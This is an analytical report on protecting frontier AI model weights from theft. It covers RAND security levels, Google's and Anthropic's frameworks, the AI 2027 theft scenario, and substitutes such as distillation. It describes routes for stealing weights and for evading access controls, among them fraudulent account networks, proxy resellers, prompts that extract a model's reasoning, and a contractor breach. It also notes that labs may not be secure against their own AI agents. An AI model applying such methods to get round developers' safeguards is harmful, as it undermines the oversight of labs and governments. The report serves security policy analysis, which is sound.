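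The data can't show which estimate is right. They consist of 27 observations, one per company per year. The estimate of research compute comes from a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong, since it practically amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed. The estimate based on raw compute rests on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed it. All the data also come from a time when AI did hardly any of the research.

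The dispute continued in 2026. When Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed, AI Futures Project wrote that AI research as a whole must have sped up much less, because compute is limited. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examined when AI labour can replace human labour, but it explicitly left out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments stops the acceleration, so its results can't settle the dispute over compute.

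The continuing gain could itself grow, because better algorithms let a laboratory run more copies on the same chips, and those copies can then find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu worked out when this loop would keep accelerating without new hardware, assuming an AI that can fully replace human researchers. If labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, the loop accelerates only if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. In the middle case, between hard and easy substitution, the condition is φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. φ describes how past progress affects new discoveries (below 1, further improvements get harder to find), γ is the weight on compute, and λ falls below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate effort. With equal weights on labour and compute and no duplication, φ has to be above 0.5.

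A thief with a model capable of full automation might therefore start a loop of this kind on its existing chips. If the model only provides uplift, the thief's own staff still have to do part of the work, and their number doesn't grow when the algorithms improve. This is a good reason to treat the theft of a fully automated researcher as much more dangerous than the theft of a good assistant.

### How much of the uplift is in the weights

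Google expects research to speed up through "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", which would make the loss of the weights less serious. It uses this point, not one about compute, to argue against much costlier security.

Google is surely right that a model needs tools and organization around it, but Google's conclusion follows only if the thief cannot supply them. Even if the thief gets only half the uplift, in the first example it would still be 6 months of progress further ahead after a year than it would have been at its old pace.

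The ideal test would compare an old and a new model with the same staff and tools, and then the same model with different staff and tools. Staff surveys at Anthropic are a much rougher substitute. According to AI Futures Project, a group of heavy users in September 2025 put their coding speed-up from Sonnet 4.5 at 1.25 times, and a survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times for Mythos Preview. Such a large change within seven months at the same company suggests the model matters a great deal. But the two surveys used different samples and different kinds of average, employees probably overestimate their own speed-up, and Anthropic's tools could also have improved in the meantime.

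Some evidence also supports Google's side. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's grading cited Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.6, in which users reported speed-ups from 30% to 700%. If that is accurate, the benefit of the same model depends heavily on who uses it and for what. A thief with poor tools or inexperienced staff might be near the bottom of that range.

But the thieves with the most to gain already have good tools and staff. A rival laboratory has spent years connecting its own, weaker models to its code and experiments, so it could replace them with the stolen model and keep most of the rest. Workflow software is also easier to steal than weights. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have probably been taking code from the leading American AI company for years before they steal a model. A model that is good at programming can also help the thief build any tools it still lacks.

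In a note on how it tests for research ability, Google writes that it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. This makes Google's own speed-up a reasonable upper limit for a thief, but it doesn't show that a well-equipped thief would gain much less. The workflow argument therefore seems strongest for criminal gangs and states without a serious AI laboratory, which lack the compute and researchers to gain much anyway. For a leading rival, the argument mostly suggests a delay of weeks or months.

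Google doesn't repeat the argument for a model that can fully automate a research team's work. This makes sense, because such a model should be able to set up its own workflow.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues follow one imaginary theft from planning to consequences. They based the scenario partly on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They warn that their forecast is much less grounded after the end of 2026, and they set the theft in February 2027.

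The story has two fictional companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain's model Agent-1 speeds up its algorithmic progress by 50%, and the authors estimate that stealing it would speed up Chinese research by nearly as much. If so, Google's point about workflows would matter little. The authors attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute, so a 50% speed-up in algorithmic progress would raise the overall pace by about 25%.

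China's leaders think they may get only one chance to steal a model, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. They have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model. They wait until OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the company's algorithmic progress, and then steal it with the help of insiders.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the security assumptions behind this. It defines each security level as a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of the matching class from stealing the weights within two months. Leading American start-ups stay at level 2 until 2026, partly because about 1,000 employees work with the weights every day. They reach level 3 during 2026, when research uplift makes their lead of about six months worth protecting. Level 3 isn't meant to stop a state, so China can steal Agent-2 even though OpenBrain's security works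 as intended. After the theft, OpenBrain moves to level 4 and closes most of its data centres' outside connections. Dean expects moving from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months, even as a top priority for the government.

At the time of the theft, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, on weaker and more varied chips. Agent-2 helps with the engineering, and within a month or so DeepCent uses its hardware almost as efficiently as OpenBrain. But in August 2027 it is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace. AI 2027 attributes this mainly to a lack of compute, since DeepCent has 10% of the world's total and OpenBrain has 20%. Under the formula with the two square roots, a laboratory with half the compute would progress at 71% of the leader's pace if both had the same model. Part of the gap between 71% and 50% may come from the model, since by then OpenBrain uses the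 much better Agent-3.

Even after the theft, DeepCent is further behind OpenBrain in ability in August 2027 than it was in mid-2026, although its lag has shrunk from six months to two. AI now speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 25 times, up from 10 times in June, so the two-month lag represents between 20 and 50 months of progress at the ordinary rate. The six-month lag in 2026 represented about nine.

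The thief would have been even further behind without the theft. If it had stayed six months behind, its AI in August would have sped up its algorithmic progress about threefold, as OpenBrain's did in February. In the story, the speedup is tenfold. Some of that difference comes from other espionage, because a spy was still passing on OpenBrain's research secrets until the summer. Both of the scenario's endings branch off after the theft, so neither shows what the same year would look like without it.

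AI Futures Project has since revised several of these assumptions. In February 2026 it judged that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later that year it raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. It also lowered its estimates of early research uplift, putting uplift at the end of 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. A thief in early 2027 might therefore get a less useful research assistant than Agent-2.

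AI Futures Project has also changed its assessment of security. In its scenario, OpenBrain reaches SL3 by mid-2026, but the group doesn't think OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that level, because neither is yet secure against its own AI agents. It says security may be better for the weights alone. The group has long regarded theft of the weights as likely. Its role-playing exercise begins in April 2027 with the weights already stolen, which it describes as the last point in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction.

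In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI research in mid-2026, and by August 2027 DeepCent has almost all of China's compute. AI Futures Project now says that the merger doesn't seem to have happened, and of its revisions this one matters most for the thief's gain. It still considers 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's compute, but if several companies continue to divide that share, each may have only a few per cent. A company with 3% that steals from a leader with 20% has about a seventh of the leader's compute, which is much closer to the thief with a tenth than to DeepCent with half. Unless labour turns out to replace compute easily, such a company would gain far more from having the stolen model immediately than from using it for research.

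## Matching the security level to the likely thief

A developer choosing a security level for a dangerous model has to work out who could do harm with it, which of them could steal it, and how quickly everyone else could adapt after a theft. The level should be high enough to stop anyone who could both steal the model and do serious harm with it. It can be lower if the harm would fade as defences improve.

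A model that can guide someone with little training through making a chemical weapon would help a small terrorist group a great deal, but such a group could hardly break into a well-defended company. A foreign intelligence service could probably steal the model, though it would gain little because its government can already hire chemists. Moderate security therefore stops most of the thieves who would gain much from the model. A model that speeds up AI research is a harder case, because the organizations best equipped to use it are large laboratories and the states behind them, and those states are also the most capable thieves.

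### Google's reasons for each danger

Google gives a separate reason for each security level it recommends, so readers can compare research uplift with the other dangers in its framework.

| Danger | Google's reason for the level | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A theft could be very damaging, but the people the model helps most are poor thieves | SL2 | SL2+ |
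| Cyberattacks | Capable attackers may want the model, but defences may improve too | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself | Not covered | SL2+ |
| Faster AI research | A thief could go on to more powerful models, with effects that may last | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automated AI research | A thief with enough compute could soon go far beyond the other thresholds | SL4 | SL4 |

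For weapons, Google concedes that a theft could be highly damaging because some are hard to defend against. It still does not call for SL3, because the groups that would gain most are unlikely to mount an OC3-level attack. This argument holds only if those groups have to steal the model themselves. If an employee publishes the weights, a group that could never have broken in can download them.

Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that can help with cyberattacks. It still recommends a lower security level because defenders can automate their work too. Google gave the same reason in version 2.0 for calling the net harm of a theft "relatively ambiguous". But defenders may be slow to adapt. RAND's list of past attacks includes the SamSam ransomware of 2015 to 2018, which exploited flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. A breach of the password manager LastPass began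 with a flaw that could have been fixed more than two years earlier.

Research uplift is different because no patch can undo a rival's faster progress, and the theft leaves less time to adapt to whatever the rival builds next. Google therefore thinks the effects may last. But they don't necessarily keep growing, because a rival close behind would soon have built a similar model itself.

### What changed with SL2+

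In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google raised the security level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation from RAND's SL2 to its own SL2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These include background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk, tests that imitate well-resourced attackers, and staff who look for intruders around the clock. In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research centre GovAI welcomed the change because the industry increasingly sees insiders as a serious risk.

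But SL3 should also stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. SL2+ now covers much the same attackers, so the two levels differ mainly in how strict their defences are. In 2025, research uplift called for protection against a more capable class of attacker than weapons did. Since April 2026, the difference has been only a few extra measures, such as controls on copying data out.

The change made no model less secure, since Google raised the other levels and left SL3 where it was. But the reason given for the weapons level no longer quite matches the level itself, because Google still says that the groups most helped by such a model are unlikely to attack at the OC3 level, yet now recommends measures against OC3 attackers. The most likely explanation is that an employee or a criminal gang could pass the weights on to someone else, which also matters for research uplift.

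### Whether SL3 stops the right thief

Using a stolen model to build more powerful ones takes data centres and skilled researchers, which most attackers covered by SL3 don't have.

| Possible thief | Could it use the model for AI research? | Attacker class | Should SL3 stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang or terrorist group | Hardly | Up to OC3 | Yes |
| Employee acting alone | No, but could publish or sell the weights | OC3 | Yes |
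| Rival laboratory using industrial spies | Yes, but it gains little if it is only slightly behind | OC3 | Yes |
| State without a serious AI laboratory | Hardly | OC4 or OC5 | No |
| Laboratory with a capable state behind it | Yes | OC4 or OC5 | No |

Of the thieves that SL3 should stop, only a rival laboratory could make much direct use of the model's help with research. An American competitor would gain little from the theft because it is already close behind. A Chinese laboratory could gain more, but it might get help from a state that can mount OC4 operations, which SL3 is not designed to stop.

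Google doesn't say who it expects to steal a model at this threshold. It mentions the thief's compute only when explaining why it recommends SL4, which means protection against most ordinary state operations. SL4 may be too little for a fully automated researcher, because a state that understood what the model could do might make stealing it a top priority and use an OC5 operation.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard did not cover states that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes Anthropic's defences at the launch of Claude Opus 4, reprints the company's reason for excluding them, which was that further testing should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

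This is a sensible condition, and a model that mainly helps beginners make weapons could meet it. But Anthropic's policy at the time also applied ASL-3 security to its lower research threshold. A model that can replace junior researchers would be much less likely to meet the condition, because a state with a large AI laboratory is among those best able to use it.

### The case for SL3

SL3 could still be worth having if it makes theft somewhat harder for states, because a small drop in the chance of the most harmful theft can matter more than a large drop in the chance of a less harmful one. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Expected harm is each thief's chance of success times the harm the theft would do, summed over both thieves.

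| Thief | Harm if it succeeds | Chance at SL2 | Chance at SL3 | Chance at SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang or employee | 1 | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| State-backed laboratory | 10 | 60% | 50% | 15% |
| **Expected harm** | | 6.3 | 5.05 | 1.52 |

Moving from SL2 to SL3 lowers the expected harm by 1.25. Most of this, 1.0, comes from the state-backed laboratory, although its chance of stealing the weights falls by only ten percentage points. With these numbers, SL3 is useful but leaves most of the expected harm in place. Moving on to SL4 lowers it by about another 3.5.

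RAND's work gives some reason to expect SL3 to hinder states. Its researchers listed 38 ways to attack model weights and judged that eight were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 but possible for OC4 or OC5. Most of the routes open to a state are therefore open to weaker attackers too, so a developer has to defend them at SL3 anyway.

However, a state can carry out the same kinds of attack with more skill, and it needs only one of them to work. It can also try repeatedly. If a laboratory stops nine out of ten attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 41%. Making each attempt more expensive may not deter a state much. RAND points out that states develop tools for many operations, so reusing them costs far less than building them from scratch.

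A second argument for SL3 is that weights stolen by a gang or an employee can end up with a state-backed laboratory. A gang with no use for an AI research assistant might sell the weights to a laboratory, and an employee might publish them. Suppose the state-backed laboratory gets a copy after half of the thefts by gangs and employees in the table. The average harm from such a theft then rises from 1 to 5.5, and the benefit of moving from SL2 to SL3 rises from 1.25 to about 2.4. In this case, more than half of the benefit comes from stopping gangs and employees.

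This seems to be the best reason for SL3, because it explains why a developer should worry about people who can't use the model themselves. But it applies just as well to weapons, so it can't explain why research uplift should get a higher security level than weapons do.

SL4 would also slow down the developer's own research. If a leading developer would lose more progress than a thief would gain, it might reasonably accept some risk from states and choose SL3 as a compromise. It should then say openly that it is not trying to stop the state-backed laboratory.

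### How hard it is to stop a state

Developers may also settle for SL3 because they can't yet reach a higher level. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. It identified 38 attack routes in nine groups, including software flaws, stolen passwords, break-ins, tampered equipment from suppliers, and bribing or blackmailing staff. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these routes. Strong defences against one group do not make up for gaps in another, so a laboratory with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

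Organizations that spend heavily on security have still suffered serious breaches. RAND's examples include several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. RAND also cites a US intelligence assessment that multiple foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US critical infrastructure.

RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do, but they disagreed about states. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others said no system could be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. The mismatch between SL3 and its likely thief matters much less if the first group is right, but if the second is right, even SL5 may not protect a model that a leading state badly wants. RAND expected that its assessments might underestimate the threat, since analysts know only some of the methods that states use.

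RAND assumes that more of the defences will fail at each higher level, so it calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4, developers should no longer trust software alone at the most critical points and should build protections into hardware, which may mean changing how they set up data centres. The security team also needs people experienced in defending against states.

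SL4 includes confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it. Many of RAND's experts thought this would be a major improvement and feasible soon, although in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others considered such a reduction unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better software could ease this disagreement by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

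RAND said that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A laboratory at SL5 would have to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except when serving users. RAND gave no timetable for SL4 or SL5, but said that some of the work could take years.

### Progress since 2024

A task force led by Thiergart and colleagues, which began work in March 2025, wants leading AI companies to be capable of SL5 by around 2028 or 2029 and then able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its first draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things a laboratory can't obtain at short notice.

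Chips are one source of delay. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them or has physical access to the hardware, and they found that current commercial chips do not meet this standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial manufacturers do not design for physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a laboratory has to persuade chipmakers to include them long before it needs them.

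The draft would also change how laboratories train models. The weights would stay in sealed-off areas, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Data too large to send within that limit would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

A state can also recruit an employee or place one of its own people in the company. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, up to interviews with the employee and references. They describe this as the strongest feasible private version of a government security clearance, but are not sure it would be enough for SL5. Companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

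Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the parallel scale for algorithmic secrets. They think an AI company can probably reach the third level without changing its structure much, but that the fourth and fifth are likely to reshape how it operates and may require government help. They expect security to conflict with productivity more for secrets than for weights, so SL4 for weights alone may be somewhat easier to reach.

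For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what should come first. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, confidential computing fourth, and tamper-proof hardware for storing weights eighth. A government that threatens consequences might discourage a theft that a company can't prevent. But some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and they acknowledge that the company could profit from several of their recommendations.

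Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, went further and proposed a national effort to reach that level. Nevo also expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. If so, a gang with good AI tools could eventually carry out attacks that once required a state, and the same defences would keep out fewer of the thieves the developer chose them to stop.

These estimates make SL3 more defensible for a laboratory that already has a model with research uplift. The laboratory can't wait until 2028 to protect that model, and SL3 may be the best it can manage in the meantime. But this argument rests on what is possible today and doesn't show that SL3 is enough.

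### How secure the developers are

Outsiders have little evidence of how secure the developers are. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at roughly SL3. AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that level, except perhaps for the weights alone. Google says that its security may often exceed the levels it recommends and that it tests its defences with simulated attacks. But the GovAI commentary on version 3.1 notes that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

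Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of its security in May 2025. It had added more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10% it had expected to need. Company devices would run only approved software, and Anthropic had set up decoys to reveal intruders. It also introduced a limit on outgoing data. RAND's experts had disagreed sharply about such limits, with some calling them very effective and others saying they would not work and would severely disrupt normal use. Anthropic called its own version preliminary and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

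On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 covered. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access rather than skill. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and can't request it. An engineer with access who copies the weights for money would therefore fall outside the standard, even without special training or a connection to a state.

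This makes ASL-3 weaker than RAND's SL3, which should stop even disgruntled employees with real access. ASL-3 therefore did not promise protection against the employees best placed to leak a model or sell it to a state-backed laboratory, even though stopping them is the best reason for choosing SL3.

Despite the exclusion, Anthropic still restricted these employees' access to the weights. Anyone who wanted access had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the access expired automatically. One dishonest engineer would have to deceive a colleague or find an accomplice. But the standard no longer required Anthropic to prevent such a theft, and Anthropic made this change just as it was putting the standard into effect for the first time.

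### Known thefts and unauthorized access

The public record includes leaks of weights, thefts of trade secrets and unauthorized use of models, but none of the incidents below is a known theft of weights by a state.

| Incident | What the intruder or leaker obtained | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of a Meta model, 2023 | The model itself | Yes, and they became public |
| Leak of a Mistral model, reported in January 2024 | The model itself | Yes, and they became public |
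| Breach of OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | Private information about its technology | None reported |
| Theft of trade secrets from Google, charged in 2024 | Files on AI chips and data-centre software | Not among the charges |
| Unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of the model | None reported |

After the two leaks that RAND counted, anyone with suitable hardware could run the models, including laboratories that had not tried to steal them. The leaks show that weights can reach capable users without a state attack.

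In the OpenAI case, a hacker reportedly got into the company's internal messaging system. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says the hacker obtained private information about OpenAI's technology. Such information could help a rival improve its own methods, but the rival would still have to train a model.

In the Google case, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at the company, with copying hundreds of confidential files about its AI computing systems while he was secretly involved with companies in China. The case shows that an employee can take valuable AI technology without breaking in. The files covered hardware and the software that runs it, so they could help a laboratory build or run its data centres but would not give it a trained model.

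In the most recent incident, in April 2026, an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given an outside contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. This happened on the day the company began a limited release. The group did not get the weights, but it got past restrictions on a model that Anthropic had chosen not to offer to the general public, and it did so through a supplier, one of the routes RAND had listed.

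The lack of a known theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND found that the most persistent attackers usually stay hidden for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

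## Checking the ways to gain the same uplift without stealing weights

A rival that can't steal a model's weights may still be able to buy access to the model, train its own model on the answers, copy the methods behind it, or wait for a similar open-weight model. Securing the weights therefore denies the rival only the research uplift it can't get in any of these ways.

In the earlier example, a rival makes 12 months of progress in a year at its old pace, or 24 if a stolen model doubles that pace, so the theft adds 12 months. But if the rival could get half the uplift through an ordinary account, it would make 18 months of progress without the theft, and the theft would add only 6. If it could get all of the uplift through the account, even perfect weight security would not slow it down.

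Securing weights can still be worthwhile when another route leads to the same uplift, because closing both routes may achieve a lot even if closing only one achieves little. A developer decides who can buy access to its models and has some control over distillation and over who learns its methods, but it has no control over whether another company publishes a model that is nearly as good.

### Buying access

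Any customer, including a rival laboratory, can use a published model for AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of doing so through fraudulent accounts. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic said Alibaba had used Claude models to develop internal training infrastructure and to research model architecture and reinforcement learning environments. If the accusation is true, Alibaba got research uplift from Claude without having the weights, although the accusation doesn't establish how much Claude sped up its research.

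Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. In a February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic said that three other Chinese laboratories had broken both this regional ban and its terms of service. By then it had also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which people running fraudulent accounts exploited most often.

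Determined buyers still get access to Claude. Resellers called proxy services spread requests over many fraudulent accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes other ways around the ban. Moonshot AI, a Beijing laboratory, allegedly used 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. MiniMax allegedly ran a proxy service through an undisclosed shell company. SenseTime's training data allegedly included Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, a method that doesn't require the laboratory to have an account.

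The regional ban doesn't affect American rivals. A contract can forbid them from training on a model's answers, but a ban on using the model for ordinary research help would be very hard to enforce.

Paid access is a worse substitute for stolen weights when a laboratory wants many copies working all day. Alibaba's traffic allegedly peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. If each exchange occupied one copy of the model for a minute, that traffic would keep about 2,100 copies running continuously. This is a lot of help, but it is less than a tenth of the 25,000 copies that a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run in the example based on *AI 2027*.

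The price of buying access matters too. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model. At that price, a copy writing 50 tokens a second would cost about $216 a day, and 25,000 copies would cost about $2 billion a year. A thief would pay for chips and electricity instead, but not for the developer's profit margin, and nobody could cut off the thief's access.

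A developer can also limit who gets its best model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) alleges that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The report says that only one of its misuse cases involved a model in the Fable or Mythos class, and that case was also one of distillation. Anthropic can only count the misuse it notices, but stronger limits on the best models seem to have made some difference.

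### Training on another model's answers

Distillation uses one model, the teacher, to train another, the student. A developer writes many prompts that call for the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher and collects the answers. It then trains the student to predict those answers token by token, until the student gives similar answers to new prompts. In the strict sense of the term, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone, but companies that distil a rival's model usually have only the text.

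Answers are more useful for training if they include the teacher's reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. Anthropic also said that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

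The table gives Anthropic's counts for the largest campaigns it has alleged. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together | Reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
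| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one part of the campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | No count reported |
| Zhipu | June to July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one part of the campaign |

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The earlier figures for Alibaba come from a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare reported. They cover some of the same period as the later figures, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. They also work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account, compared with about 43,000 in the later count. Alibaba may have started using each account much more heavily, or Anthropic may have grouped the accounts differently.

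Other American companies have made similar accusations. Just Security traces them to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026 OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo making the same kind of accusation against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. Google reported an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In September three US security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

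The accused companies have said little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June the state newspaper Global Times asked Alibaba for comment but got no answer before publication (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The same article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US agencies' claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

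The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the claim that companies used thousands of false accounts to distil a model they had no permission to use. Anthropic itself agrees that distillation has legitimate uses. It says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs in the infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports, so outsiders should treat its exact counts with some caution.

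### What distillation transfers

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the student learned. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives a rough independent estimate that distillation may let a laboratory reach a given level of ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation would narrow that gap but not close it.

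Some of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. One with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but just 33.8% in science, where guessing would give 25%. Narrow skills therefore seem to transfer much more easily than broad knowledge.

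Developers can probably get enough data for distillation. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a student model also needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, so its developer has to build the training environments and pay for the compute. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation.

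These limits matter for research uplift because distillation mainly helps a laboratory catch up with the teacher model. To go further, the laboratory has to run its own experiments, and distillation doesn't provide the chips for them. Distillation can therefore replace part of the one-off gain from stealing weights more easily than it can replace the continuing gain. It can still provide some of the continuing gain, because the February campaigns focused on programming, tool use and long tasks, which are all useful in AI research.

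Someone with the weights would also be much better at distillation. They could generate as many answers as their chips allowed, read all of the reasoning and use the model's full output probabilities. A distiller with paid access gets fewer answers, less of the reasoning and less of the probability data, and has no outputs to train on if the company only uses the model internally.

### Stolen methods and departing staff

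A laboratory might gain more from stealing algorithmic secrets than from stealing weights, because stolen weights lose most of their value once the laboratory has a better model of its own. A method that makes training three times as efficient is worth as much to the laboratory as tripling its training chips. The laboratory can apply the method to every later model, and the method becomes more valuable as the laboratory buys more chips.

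This argument is a particular problem for the claim that research uplift is a reason to secure weights. The leader uses its research model to find better methods. If a spy passes every new method to a rival, the rival hardly needs the model, because it could nearly keep up with the leader's discoveries even if its own researchers worked no faster than before.

But the spy can supply new results only until the leader finds the spy or restricts who can see them, whereas a stolen model keeps helping the thief for as long as the thief wants to use it. The thief must also find out for itself whether a method suits its hardware and data.

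Epoch AI doubts that copying methods is enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader would make further progress. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so they help the laboratories with the most compute most. MiniMax and Zhipu also still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to find out for themselves what works, despite copying.

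Methods may also stay secret only briefly, even without spies. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less compute for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information. If competitors will soon work out a method anyway, stealing it saves them only a matter of months. This weakens the claim that methods last longer than weights, at least for methods whose results are visible in a published model.

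Researchers carry knowledge between jobs, and their general skill is hard to separate from a former employer's secrets. They move between American and Chinese laboratories in both directions, but the leading American companies pay more. Epoch AI puts pay for junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for local prices, the American pay is still about twice as high. Hiring is therefore a less effective way for a Chinese laboratory to gain this knowledge than for an American competitor that can match the salary.

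Weight security is therefore less valuable when methods can also be stolen, but it still helps. A thief with only the methods must still spend months and a great deal of compute on training, which a thief with the weights can skip. A thief with both gets a working research model and the knowledge to build its successor.

### Waiting for an open-weight model

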